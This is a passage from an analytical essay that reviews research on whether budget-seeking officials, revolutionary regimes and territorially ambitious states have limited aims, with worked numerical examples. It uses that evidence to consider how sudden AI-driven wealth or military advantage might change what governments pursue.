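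Hvide and Panos also found that firms started by share owners had about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets. A second filter that favours well-run companies could therefore partly offset the first. If people with unlimited wants were 1.5 times as likely to found a company but only 0.8 times as likely to succeed, they would make up 29% of successful founders, hardly more than their share of the population.

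Researchers could get a better estimate by asking a large group of people the ideal-life question before any of them had started a company, then following them for years. If 25% of the group wanted the top prize, but 40% of those who went on to found companies did, the factor for that filter would be 2. Asking founders only after they have succeeded would be cheaper, but wealth and status may by then have changed what they want. The researchers should ask about control as well as money, because the second filter probably selects more strongly for people who can't bear to hand over a company than for people who want a larger fortune.

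## Budget records and surveys of officials: government agencies and armed forces

The head of a government agency can't sell it or take home the money it doesn't spend. Officials may still want their agencies to grow, and the economist William Niskanen built a theory on the assumption that they do. He set it out in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the size of the budget. Even officials who care little about pay need money for the changes they want to make in the public interest.

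### An agency that takes all its funders will give

An agency usually offers its funders a year's work for a year's budget, which they must accept or reject as a whole, whereas a shop sells goods one at a time. The agency also knows its costs better than its funders do. Niskanen concluded that it would take the largest budget they would approve to avoid losing its services.

Suppose Q units of an agency's work are worth 100Q − Q² million dollars to its funders and cost 60Q million. The next unit is then worth about 100 − 2Q million and costs 60 million. These amounts are equal when Q is 20, so funders who knew the costs would stop there.

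| Units produced | Worth to the funders | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| 30 | $2.1 billion | $1.8 billion | $300 million |
| 40 | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| 50 | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion | −$500 million |

Niskanen's agency produces 40 units and takes $2.4 billion, exactly what the work is worth to the funders. Each of the last 20 units costs more than it is worth, but the gain on the first 20 covers the loss. Even this agency stops at 40, because the funders would do better to close it than to pay for 41.

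Lower costs would not make the agency grow much. The funders have no use for more than 50 units, so if the cost per unit fell from $60 million to $10 million, the agency would produce 50 units on a budget of $2.5 billion. The work would cost only $500 million, and Niskanen called the rest "fat". Higher demand from the funders would have a far larger effect. If they valued Q units at 200Q − Q² million dollars, the agency would produce 100 units on a budget of $10 billion. Niskanen therefore expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their agency's work, with help from the suppliers who profit from it.

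Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, treated the budget as the result of bargaining and concluded that the legislature, rather than ambitious officials, mainly determines how much government grows. In the example, funders who knew the true cost could offer $1.2 billion for 20 units and refuse to pay for more. The same officials, who want just as much as before, would then get half the budget. An agency's budget size is therefore poor evidence of what its officials want unless we also know how hard the funders bargained.

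### What officials may want instead

In the 1970s the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed that officials care about the part of the budget they can spend as they like. David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, also argues that officials would want this surplus rather than the largest total budget. An official who produces 40 units has to spend the whole $2.4 billion on them. One who produces 20 and still persuades the funders to pay $1.6 billion has $400 million left for better offices, extra staff or a favourite project.

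An official who wants a surplus asks for a smaller budget than Niskanen's official does, but isn't necessarily easier to satisfy. If the work were worth 200Q − Q² to the funders, the largest possible surplus would rise from $400 million to $4.9 billion. Better offices would soon satisfy an official who wants comfort, but a favourite project might absorb any amount.

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy suggested in 1991 that senior officials care most about the status and interest of their work. In his view, they would rather advise ministers than run a large payments office, so they may accept budget cuts and hand routine work to others. From 1988, Britain moved much of this work into separate bodies called Next Steps agencies. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's explanation by interviewing 77 senior officials, 51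 of them retired. They found that politicians had done most to create the agencies, that some officials enjoyed management, and that the reforms gave senior officials more management work.

The interviews covered only four departments, and people may misremember their motives or flatter themselves. Dunleavy had relied almost entirely on budget figures, which can't show why officials accepted a cut. Marsh and colleagues still considered his model a significant advance on the idea that officials maximise budgets. If his model is even partly right, many senior officials would be content with a small staff and a minister who listens.

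James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thought that agencies put autonomy before money. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, explains that Wilson meant undisputed control of a field of policy, with few rival agencies and few constraints from politicians. Growth can threaten this autonomy because each new duty brings more legislators and interest groups who expect a say. An agency may therefore turn down work that would enlarge its budget. Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* describes the FBI as a reluctant participant in the war on drugs. The Army Corps of Engineers took on environmental goals after a 1969 law, but Ellison attributes this to its wish to protect its autonomy. The Corps went on developing water resources much as before.

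Niskanen replied to Wilson's book in *Getting Down to Details*, a review in Reason. He argued that economic theories of bureaucracy are meant to explain the general relation between governments and agencies, much as economists try to explain markets rather than particular firms. This reasonably defends the theory as an account of total public spending, but it doesn't establish whether the head of any given agency wants the largest possible budget, and Wilson's cases suggest that some don't.

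### Officials' opinions and officials' pay

Julie Dolan, a political scientist, surveyed members of the Senior Executive Service, the US government's top career officials, in 1996 and 1997. *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?* (2002) compares their views on spending with those of the American public. Government Executive (2002) reports that 47% of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the officials. The environment and foreign aid were the only two of the survey's 15 programmes on which the officials were keener than the public to spend more.

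They didn't favour their own agencies either. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and they thought public schools deserved an increase more. Dolan cautions that people tend to be generous with public money in surveys, and that officials know more about what the government already spends. Even an official who sincerely thinks health spending is high enough may fight for every dollar of her department's budget, because another department would get whatever she gave up.

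Pay records don't depend on what officials say about themselves. If agency growth raised salaries, officials would have a selfish reason to seek it, but Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found no significant positive link in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989). Their *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994) gives more detail on the study, which examined pay changes between 1980 and 1985 in a sample of 15,000 white-collar federal employees in 45 agencies. Growth had a significant effect in only one of their many tests, where an agency would have had to double in size to raise salaries by 4.4%. That effect was no longer significant without the Department of Defense.

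Congress sets most federal white-collar pay on a national scale, and promotion depends heavily on seniority, so an agency's growth does little to raise its employees' pay. Between 1949 and 1990, the state and local government workforce grew by 292% and the federal civilian workforce by only 63%, yet average federal pay stayed 22% to 39% higher than state and local pay. Johnson and Libecap attribute the higher pay to unions that lobbied for better pay rules. Federal employees could evidently raise their pay without making their agencies bigger. However, the studies mostly cover ordinary staff, and an agency's head may gain prestige from growth even if nobody's salary changes.

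Total public spending is harder to interpret. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects studies that assess Niskanen's theory. One of them, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand could account for only about half of the public sector's growth. Ambitious officials may have caused some of the rest, but so may politicians who wanted to reward their supporters.

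The American Pension Office grew for that second reason, according to Wilson's *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975). After the Civil War it paid pensions to Union veterans disabled by their service. A powerful veterans' organisation pressed for more, and in 1890 Congress extended the pensions to veterans whose disabilities had nothing to do with the war. Congress also often passed special acts for individuals who still didn't qualify. The office's officials had no need to seek a larger budget because Congress kept increasing it. By 1891 the commissioner was calling the office the largest executive bureau in the world.

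### Armed forces: threats, rivals or available money

Funders have more trouble judging what they get from an army than from a pension office, because a year without an attack may mean that the army's weapons deterred one or that nobody was planning one. An army might therefore seem the agency most likely to take whatever it can. If military budgets follow threats, they should fall after a victory, but if they follow the money available, they should stay high as long as the country stays rich.

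The United States was the richest country in the world after the Second World War, but it cut its army from over 8 million people to about half a million. Wilson reports that military spending fell from $91 billion a year in early 1945 to just over $10 billion in the spring of 1947. Spending rose quickly again only in 1950, when the United States entered the Korean War and began building a force to counterbalance the Soviet Union's. The country had also disbanded nearly all of its forces after the Civil War and the First World War. In the 19th century, Congress authorised more than 2,000 coastal guns, but barely 6% of them were ever installed.

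Wilson concluded that politicians had determined the size of the American military until 1950, and he thought this was still largely true in the following decades, despite the influence of arms manufacturers. The Navy had over 1,000 ships in 1955 and about 700 twenty years later, while the Air Force went from nearly 24,000 aircraft to fewer than 14,000. These figures exaggerate the decline, because the newer weapons were more powerful and more expensive. Wilson says that the military could not keep itself at the size it preferred, which suggests that admirals and generals wanted more than their funders would give them.

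Some US presidents have based defence spending on the money available as well as on threats. President Truman gave defence a third of the federal budget, and President Eisenhower limited it to 10% of national output. Limits like these rise as the budget or the economy grows, even if no enemy becomes more dangerous. In a January 2026 post on Truth Social, President Trump called for a 2027 military budget of $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. He mentioned dangerous times, but also said he would have stayed at $1 trillion without the income from tariffs.

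Over longer periods, available money explains less of military spending. The United States spent about 10% of its output on defence in the mid-1950s and about 3% in the late 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The economy grew roughly fourfold in between, but military spending after inflation changed little, so the country used most of its extra wealth for other things.

Whether military spending by two rival states levels off depends on how strongly each responds to the other. If each wants $20 billion for its own needs plus 80% of what the other spends, they will settle at $100 billion each, however rich they become. If each wants $20 billion plus 105% of what the other spends, no level satisfies both, and they will stop only when they run out of money or agree to stop. This can happen even if neither is greedy, because each state's defences can alarm the other, a problem known as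 the security dilemma. The American build-up of 1950 doesn't show which pattern applied, because the Korean War and the rivalry with the Soviet Union both pushed spending up.

### When the state becomes far richer

Most of this evidence suggests that agencies seek more resources only as far as their funders allow. Many officials want interesting work, autonomy or a comfortable surplus more than the largest possible budget, and those who do want the largest budget have often had to accept cuts. But the funders refused them when money was scarce. A legislature that turns down a new fleet today is usually protecting schools, pensions or taxpayers. If AI made the state a thousand times richer, the legislature could fund the fleet without sacrificing any of those, so it would have less reason to refuse.

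Eisenhower's limit would then allow a military budget a thousand times larger, even if no threat had grown and no general had asked for more. A limit based on what defence requires would not expand in this way, but it would be harder to agree on because the military knows more than its funders about what it needs. AI could help a legislature check the military's claims, but it could also help the military make a more persuasive case.

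An agency with its own income might escape the funders' limit entirely. Ellison's example is the board that runs Los Angeles's water supply, which keeps its revenue in a separate fund and doesn't need the city council's approval to spend it. If an agency could earn large sums from AI systems it controlled, it wouldn't need outside approval for its budget, and its officials' own wants would matter much more. Officials who only wanted autonomy might be content to be left alone, but a legislature would find it hard to restrain a successor who wanted more.

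## Historical comparison: do revolutionary regimes moderate?

A legislature can limit an agency's budget, but a regime that has seized the whole state is limited only by its own wants, its means and the resistance of other countries. Some regimes have taken power with aims that a small share of the world could not satisfy, such as communism in every country. If most of them later settled for less, a state that led in AI might do the same.

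*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) defines a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the old state collapses and the new rulers set out to transform society. Of the 355 dictatorships it counts since 1900, only 20 began this way. The new rulers usually had a weak army and few officials, yet most immediately attacked property owners, religious institutions or foreign powers. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debts, although in October 1917 they had almost no forces outside the major cities. Cuba's leaders tried to export armed revolution across Latin America in the 1960s, against Soviet advice.

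Levitsky and Way argue that a simple desire for power can't explain the risks these rulers took, so the rulers probably meant what they said. But they add that a shared ideology distorts leaders' judgement and persuades them that radical strategies will succeed. Rulers who felt sure of winning may not have thought they were risking much.

### Pressure to behave like other states

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that competition makes states more alike. A state that ignores its rivals' successful practices falls behind or puts itself in danger, so even a regime that despises ordinary diplomacy ends up practising it. Scholars call this *socialization*. Waltz's main example was the Bolsheviks. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign commissar, expected to issue a few proclamations to the peoples of the world and then close the office. By 1921 the regime had fought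 a civil war against armies backed by Britain, France, Japan and the United States, had lost a battle outside Warsaw, and badly needed foreign goods. It signed a trade agreement with Britain and promised to stop hostile propaganda in the British Empire. A year later Trotsky's successor, Georgy Chicherin, negotiated with the capitalist powers in a top hat and tails.

Chicherin's clothes at the Genoa conference are weak evidence that the Soviet regime had changed its aims. Eighteen months later, in October 1923, Moscow backed a communist uprising in Germany. Isolation and the need for trade had changed how the regime dealt with other governments, but it was still trying to overthrow some of them.

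In *Revolution and World Order*, Armstrong (1993) asks whether revolutionary states adapt to international society or force it to change. Both can happen at once. The United States was unusual among monarchies in 1776, but it seems ordinary now partly because many other countries have become republics. A regime can therefore come to look moderate without wanting less.

The socialization argument is also hard to test. Bisley observes in *Counter-revolution, order and international politics* that every social revolution has met some counter-revolutionary response from the international system. Historians therefore can't observe how many revolutionary regimes would have moderated if other states had left them alone.

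### Fear, overconfidence and aggressive leaders

The revolutionary governments of France, Russia, China and Iran were at war in 1792, 1918, 1950 and 1980. Walt (1996), in *Revolution and War*, attributes such wars to fear and misjudgement on both sides rather than to the revolutionaries' ambitions. A revolution makes a country's strength hard to measure. Its new rulers expect foreign powers to attack them, while the foreign powers expect the revolution to spread. Each side also thinks it could win quickly, because the neighbours see an army in chaos and the revolutionaries expect sympathisers abroad to rise up. Walt calls this state of mind a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia" (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996). Both sides are usually wrong, because revolutions are harder to export and to reverse than they expect.

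Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980 fits this account well, since Saddam Hussein felt threatened by a government whose army was in disarray. If Walt is right, a war soon after a revolution is weak evidence that the regime has unlimited aims. The risk of war should also fall as each side learns how strong the other is and how far the revolution will spread.

But upheaval doesn't always lead to war. After the French revolution of July 1830, France could have fought the conservative powers over Belgium, but leaders on both sides worked to keep the peace. The 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe didn't lead to war with the West either, because the new governments wanted to join it. So whether a revolution leads to war must depend partly on what the new rulers want.

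Research on leaders supports this. Earlier studies found that revolutions tend to bring particularly aggressive leaders to power. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) shows that revolutions also often produce personalist dictatorships, which lack institutions strong enough to constrain or punish the leader. Revolutions that end this way are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that end in other forms of government. Nouri's thesis *Revolution and International Tension*, which examines sixty revolutions, puts more weight on their social character, the misery they cause and their effect on the balance of threat.

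Revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in a war, according to Levitsky and Way. Civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions they studied. Neither figure shows how much of this was due to the regimes' own aims and how much to their enemies' actions.

The two explanations differ most on how long the danger lasts. Mutual confusion should clear up within some years, but a leader's aims may last as long as the leader does. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas, 2017) found that revolutionary events reduced economic growth only in the short term, whereas revolutionary leaders raised the chance of international sanctions in the long term. Other governments impose sanctions, so part of this long-term effect may come from a grudge they still hold. Still, *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim, 2016) found that revolutionary leaders' mass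 killings are not confined to their early years in power, which suggests that at least some of them remain extreme at home.

Such leaders also have more time to do harm. Colgan (2012), in *Measuring Revolution*, assembled data on governments from 1945 to 2004 and found that revolutionary leaders tend to be younger than others, stay in office longer and get into more international conflicts. Suppose an ordinary leader stays for eight years and has a 5% chance each year of starting a military conflict, while a revolutionary one stays for sixteen years and has a 10% chance. The ordinary leader then has a 34% chance of starting at least one conflict, and the revolutionary leader 81%.

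### How hostility strengthens a regime

Isolation and war can make a revolutionary regime much stronger, so containing one and waiting for it to moderate may fail. Levitsky and Way argue that radical policies provoke a violent reaction, which either destroys the new regime or strengthens it in three ways. Fear of a common enemy keeps its leaders united. The regime builds an army and police force whose officers belong to the revolutionary movement, which makes coups unlikely. War also gives it the excuse and the means to destroy rival parties, churches and landowning classes that might have organised an opposition.

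Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other dictatorships. In any given year, they were about a fifth as likely to collapse. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* puts the average life of a revolutionary dictatorship at nearly 40 years, against 15 for the rest. Such regimes may therefore take a long time to fall, and until they do, their aims can change only from within.

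This research also helps address survivorship bias. If the most ambitious regimes provoke enemies who destroy them, the ones that last long enough to study will look more moderate than revolutionary regimes are in general. Military defeat ended four of the 20 regimes early: Finland's in 1918, Hungary's in 1919, the Khmer Rouge's in Cambodia in 1979 and the Taliban's in 2001. Suppose half of the other 16 eventually moderated, but none of these four ever would have. The true proportion would then be 8 in 20, or 40%, so leaving out the four would overstate it by only ten percentage points.

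A regime's size may have mattered more to its survival than moderation. All four defeated regimes ruled small states exposed to invasion. Russia, China and Iran also provoked powerful enemies but were large enough to withstand them. Levitsky and Way caution that four cases are too few for a firm rule. If the pattern holds, the Khmer Rouge might have lasted much longer with the same aims in a country the size of China.

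Some regimes that compromised early also fell. Bolivia's revolutionary government scaled back its reforms and avoided a serious counter-revolution, but it never built a loyal army, and a coup removed it after twelve years. Guinea-Bissau's regime fell in much the same way after twenty-five. The longest-lived regimes are thus a poor sample, because they exclude some of the most reckless regimes and some of the most accommodating.

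### Five regimes compared

Levitsky and Way exclude Nazi Germany from the 20 because Hitler came to power through existing institutions, with support from state officials, and the German state never collapsed. The Nazi regime is still a useful comparison because its aims were as radical as any revolutionary regime's and it began with much greater resources than most.

| Regime | Declared aim | Resources | What changed | How long it took |
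|---|---|---|---|---|
| France after 1789 | Help for all peoples seeking liberty (1792) | A large population and mass conscription | Withdrew the general offer but went on conquering until its defeat | 23 years from the first war to the final defeat |
| Soviet Union | World revolution (1919) | Weak at first, later a nuclear superpower | Adopted peaceful coexistence in 1956 and let Eastern Europe go in 1989 | 37 years to the doctrine, 70 to the withdrawal |
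| China | Revolution at home and abroad | Poor under Mao, far richer afterwards | Turned to trade and reduced its support for foreign insurgents | About 30 years |
| Iran after 1979 | Export of the Islamic revolution | Oil income, but few strong allies | Accepted a ceasefire in 1988 and nuclear limits in 2015, but kept arming allied groups | Incomplete after 46 years |
| Nazi Germany | Living space in the east and a new racial order | A major industrial economy | Took more after each success | Never moderated in 12 years |

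The table can't show why a regime held back. It may have given up an aim and would not have pursued it even if it could. It may have postponed the aim until a better moment. Or it may have lacked the means, and would have acted at once if given them. Periods when the regime became stronger or its rivals became weaker can help distinguish these cases, because a regime that had really given up its aim would not have returned to it then.

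Revolutionary France renounced wars of conquest in 1790 but abandoned that restraint within a few years. In November 1792, after early victories, the new republic offered help to every people seeking liberty. It withdrew this general offer the following April, when the war was going badly, but annexed territory as it won victories from 1794 onwards. Under Napoleon, France ruled directly from Hamburg to Rome. The revolutionary creed had become less important, yet France took more territory than ever, so a regime can drop its ideology without becoming easier to satisfy. Stopping France took the combined armies of Europe. In 1818, three years after the final defeat, the victors readmitted the country, under a restored monarchy, to the circle of great powers.

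The Soviet Union had several such opportunities. Stalin announced in 1924 that socialism could succeed in one country, and in 1943 he dissolved the Comintern, which Lenin had founded to spread revolution. But once the Red Army occupied Eastern Europe, he imposed communist governments there. He may have done so to guard against another invasion from the west, which in principle would have been a limited aim. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev declared that war with capitalism was not inevitable, since nuclear weapons had made it suicidal. He still expected communism to win by other means and went on supporting revolutionaries abroad, so he seems to have postponed the revolutionary goal rather than given it up.

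Mikhail Gorbachev's decision in 1989 is better evidence that the aim had gone. The Soviet army could still have crushed the protests in Eastern Europe, as it had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Gorbachev held it back. Outside pressure contributed to his choice, since economic trouble and the burden of the arms race made empire less attractive, but poverty alone would not have stopped a ruler determined to keep these countries. By then, nobody who had led the revolution was still in power. Levitsky and Way find that unity among leaders weakens as the founding generation dies, since the founders tend to be more committed to the ideology and readier to see enemies everywhere.

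China shows that founders can change course too. Deng Xiaoping, a veteran of the Long March, the 1930s retreat that became the party's founding legend, turned the country towards foreign trade from 1978. During the 1980s China wound down its help to most of the communist insurgents it had backed in Southeast Asia, though it kept supporting the Khmer Rouge against Vietnam. Its output then grew more than thirtyfold in four decades, but it did not return to sponsoring communist revolution around the world, as it probably would have if it had stopped only for lack of money. Of the five regimes, China is the clearest case of one that gave up one unlimited aim and then became rich, although its other aims, including territorial ones, may have grown.

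Outside resistance only partly explains China's change. Fear of the Soviet Union had pushed Mao towards the United States by 1972, but the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution had also caused famine and chaos at home, so many leaders had seen where Mao's programme led. They moderated far less over their own power. In 1989 Deng and other party veterans saw the Tiananmen Square protests as a struggle to the death, and they united the leadership behind a violent crackdown. A regime may therefore stop trying to remake the world while still insisting on complete control at home. The Soviet Union had followed a similar course, adopting "socialism in one country" in the 1920s before forced collectivisation and famine.

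Iran's restraint is harder to interpret. By 1982 it had recovered most of the territory Iraq had seized, but it then invaded Iraq in the hope of toppling Saddam Hussein, and the war lasted six more years. Ayatollah Khomeini compared accepting the ceasefire to drinking poison, so his acceptance is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. After the United States removed Saddam in 2003, Iran armed militias in Iraq, and it later sent forces and weapons to Syria and Yemen. It also accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, and exceeded them only after the United States had left the agreement. In 2024 and 2025, Israel badly weakened Iran's allies, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Any restraint since then could come from a lack of means. Iran's record fits a state that fears for its survival about as well as one that still wants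 to spread its revolution, and decades of hostility have given its leaders reason to stay united.

Each of Nazi Germany's early gains helped it make the next. Hitler occupied the Rhineland in 1936, absorbed Austria in March 1938 and gained the Sudetenland that autumn, after calling it his last territorial demand in Europe. He took Prague six months later. These gains gave him Austria's gold reserves and Czechoslovakia's arms factories. Concessions did not satisfy him, because he already wanted far more than he was asking for, and they convinced him that his opponents were weak. We can't rule out that his successors would have moderated after another thirty years, as Stalin's did, but millions of people would have lived and died under the regime before anyone found out.

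Regimes that lose power don't necessarily give up their aims either. The Taliban fought a US-backed government for twenty years, retook Kabul in 2021, and again barred girls from secondary school.

### If one regime gained a large lead quickly

In the regimes that moderated, rulers met determined resistance, needed trade, saw their own programmes fail, or died and left less committed successors. AI could weaken each of these pressures if it quickly gave one regime a large advantage. Rivals could not contain a state whose weapons were far better than theirs. A state whose machines could make nearly everything it wanted would have less reason to sign trade agreements or keep them.

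Comparing regimes with and without outside support gives a rough idea of how they behave when they have more resources. Levitsky and Way argue that Soviet help made Cuba's radical foreign policy possible, because its leaders expected protection if they got into trouble. Bolivia's revolutionaries had no such patron and depended on the United States, which encouraged them to compromise. The comparison is imperfect because Bolivia's leaders also lacked a shared ideology. But oil income seems to have a similar effect, since revolutionary governments in oil-exporting states have been unusually dangerous to their neighbours. Income from AI would make a regime even less dependent on others.

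Failure at home might still change the minds of a revolutionary regime's leaders. AI could show them sooner that a policy was causing a famine, if they were willing to listen. It could also make them rich enough to continue a ruinous policy for decades.

Generational change would be slow compared with such an economy's growth. If output doubled every year, as Robin Hanson has argued it could, a regime that took thirty years to moderate would by then have about a billion times its original output. Medicine might also keep the regime's founders alive much longer. Dictators have also needed soldiers and police to obey them, and several have fallen because their security forces would not consistently suppress protests, as in Serbia in 2000 and Tunisia in 2011. Revolutionary regimes avoid this for longer than most, but their officers eventually retire, and younger ones may not share their convictions.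 Automated forces could keep obeying the founders' orders without this turnover.

A large lead could also make a regime less dangerous if fear drove it. Walt's spiral depends on rulers who feel vulnerable, and a state that nobody could attack might feel safe enough to stop escalating. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. However, it had few bombs at first, an elected government and a public that wanted its soldiers home. A regime with unlimited aims would be just as safe with such a lead, but safety would give it no reason to stop. Containment gave other countries decades to find out which kind of regime they faced. If a state's lead in AI grew quickly, they would need good evidence of its aims before it pulled ahead.

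## Conflict data and official texts: what states want

Outsiders can judge what governments want from the land they have tried to take and the documents in which they state their aims. The land is easier to count. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher, 2001) traces the use of force to change borders from the 17th century onwards. About 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with some of it changing hands, compared with about 30% after 1945. Zacher credited a growing norm against redrawing borders by force. He thought governments had backed it more for practical reasons than from conviction, and that rich countries above all feared another major war.

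But a government that obeys a rule because it fears war may still want its neighbour's land. Altman (2020) collected more complete data for *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* and found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, while attempts to take pieces of them remained common. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today they more often seize a small, thinly populated place with no garrison and hope nobody will fight over it. Altman concludes that states still try to change borders but avoid the kinds of aggression likely to start a war. If so, a state that expected a quick and easy victory from its AI-controlled weapons might take much more land than it does now, without any change in its aims.

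The small seizures of territory may not show what a country wants either. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land and the ethnicity of its people rarely explain these seizures. They suspect that officers often seize territory because being seen to do so helps their careers.

Counts of conquests also miss cases where one state controls another without annexing it. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) points out that the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not change their borders. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) finds similar restraint among the imperial powers of the 19th century, even though they were not content with what they had.

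### What a state lives on

A country that earns its income from making things may have less use for land than one that relies on oil or farming. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by relating states' territorial ambitions to their reliance on *land rents*, the income from owning land and what lies under it. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $30 to produce, the rent is $40. A conqueror can take over an oil field and collect that rent, but would find it much harder to profit from a software company, whose staff can leave or refuse to work.

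Markowitz and colleagues found that the rise of production-oriented states helps explain the decline of conquest for profit, and that states still living off land rents have a strong economic motive for it. The measure covers only that motive, not the wish for security, prestige or lost provinces. States that live off oil also tend to be less democratic, so part of the difference between the two kinds of state may come from how they are governed.

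In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer weak ones even when their wealth is easy to extract. Part of their answer is that conquest takes people and equipment away from other production, which is worth more in a productive economy. Suppose a province yields $20 billion a year in oil rents and takes 200,000 people to occupy. That is $100,000 per occupier, so a country whose occupiers could each produce more than that in other work would be better off not occupying the province.

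| Who occupies the province | Yearly cost of the occupation | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| People who could each produce $20,000 at home | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| People who could each produce $150,000 at home | $30 billion | −$10 billion |
| Machines | $2 billion | $18 billion |

The last row, which uses an invented cost for the machines, shows why AI could reverse the trend. Rich countries gave up this kind of conquest partly because their people's time had become too valuable. If machines could guard and run an oil field, occupying it would take little of anyone's time.

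At first, AI would probably make leading states even more production-oriented, since their income would come from chips, software and the companies that make them. A rival gains little by bombing a chip factory, and it can steal a model by copying a file. But once machines do nearly all the work, including building more machines, the scarce inputs will be the ones machines can't make, such as metals, sunlight and places to put things. Whoever owns those will collect most of the income, so states would come to resemble the land-oriented group. The galaxies in Bostrom's examples are also land in this sense. As far as we know, nobody lives there, so a state could take them without conquering anyone, but two states could still fight over them.

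### Russia in Ukraine, America in Greenland

Russia appears to fit the pattern. The World Bank estimates that natural resource rents usually make up a tenth or more of its output, compared with roughly 1% in the United States. Its 2022 invasion of Ukraine was also the most ambitious recent attempt at conquest. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the invasion as an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire country.

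But profit explains that war badly. Russia already had the largest territory in the world, and by invading it lost most of its European gas market and the use of about $300 billion in foreign reserves. Vladimir Putin has mostly given other reasons, including the expansion of NATO and his belief that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. He said in June 2025 that in this sense all of Ukraine was Russia's. In peace talks the following winter, Russia still demanded the part of the Donetsk region that its army had failed to capture. That is much less than the whole country, but a state can reduce its demands because it is losing soldiers and still want as much as before.

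The United States should care much less about land, yet President Trump has repeatedly said that it must own Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell. A few days later, at Davos, he ruled out using force, announced the "framework" of a deal with NATO's secretary general, and dropped the tariffs. His main stated reasons were keeping Russia and China out and defending America against missiles, but a 1951 treaty already let the United States station forces on the island. When The New York Times asked why that was not enough, he said ownership was "psychologically needed for success".

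A leader can evidently want territory even when his country gets its wealth from production, though that kind of economy may help explain why so few others wanted it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, only 17% of Americans approved of the effort to acquire Greenland. One man's wish had briefly become state policy although most of the country's people did not share it, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what "America wants".

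### Two readings of China

The dispute over China's aims is mostly about which texts to trust. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. It relies mainly on the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily; its policy magazine, Qiushi; and speeches by senior officials. It follows three phrases through these texts: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China's aims are limited and long-standing, and chiefly concern regime survival, borders, sovereignty and trade.

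*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter version for Foreign Affairs, reports that the phrase about the rising East had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. When Xi used it, he often added that China did not intend to replace the United States. The paper also examines 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and finds no mention of a wish to set the world's rules alone.

They also cite China's conduct. China gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s, and it fixed its land border with Vietnam by treaty in 1999. It makes no claim to nearly 4 million square kilometres that the Qing dynasty once ruled. It claimed Taiwan long before it reached its present strength, and they think it would want Taiwan even if the island had no military or economic value.

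These claims changed little while China's output rose from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, which is the strongest evidence for a limit. But China made some of the concessions when it was poor, and the political scientist Taylor Fravel has found that it compromised most readily when it faced unrest at home. A richer and more secure government might concede less.

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For *The long game* (2021), he assembled a database of party documents, including memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He argues China has tried to displace the United States in three stages. From 1989 it worked quietly to weaken American power over China, from 2008 it built up its own influence in Asia, and from about 2017 it extended both efforts to the whole world. He believes its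 leaders hope to lead the world by 2049. In Asia, that might mean American forces leaving Japan and South Korea. He also expects China to try to dominate new technologies, including AI.

Doshi gives most weight to the party's most authoritative statements, even when they are rare. The party ranks its statements, from the general "line" down to particular policies, and expects officials to follow them. One of his main pieces of evidence is "great changes unseen in a century", a phrase Xi introduced to China's ambassadors in late 2017. In an excerpt for China Leadership Monitor, Doshi interprets it as a judgement that American power is declining and that China should seize the opportunity. Xi also told the ambassadors that China would move closer to the centre of the world stage.

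The most explicit passages in the excerpt come from scholars and commentators. Zhang Yunling, an academic who has advised the foreign ministry, expected China to rank first in overall strength by 2050. A Chinese patriot might make that forecast without wanting to command anybody. Doshi's picture of an Asia without American troops is partly his own reconstruction of what Chinese leadership would involve.

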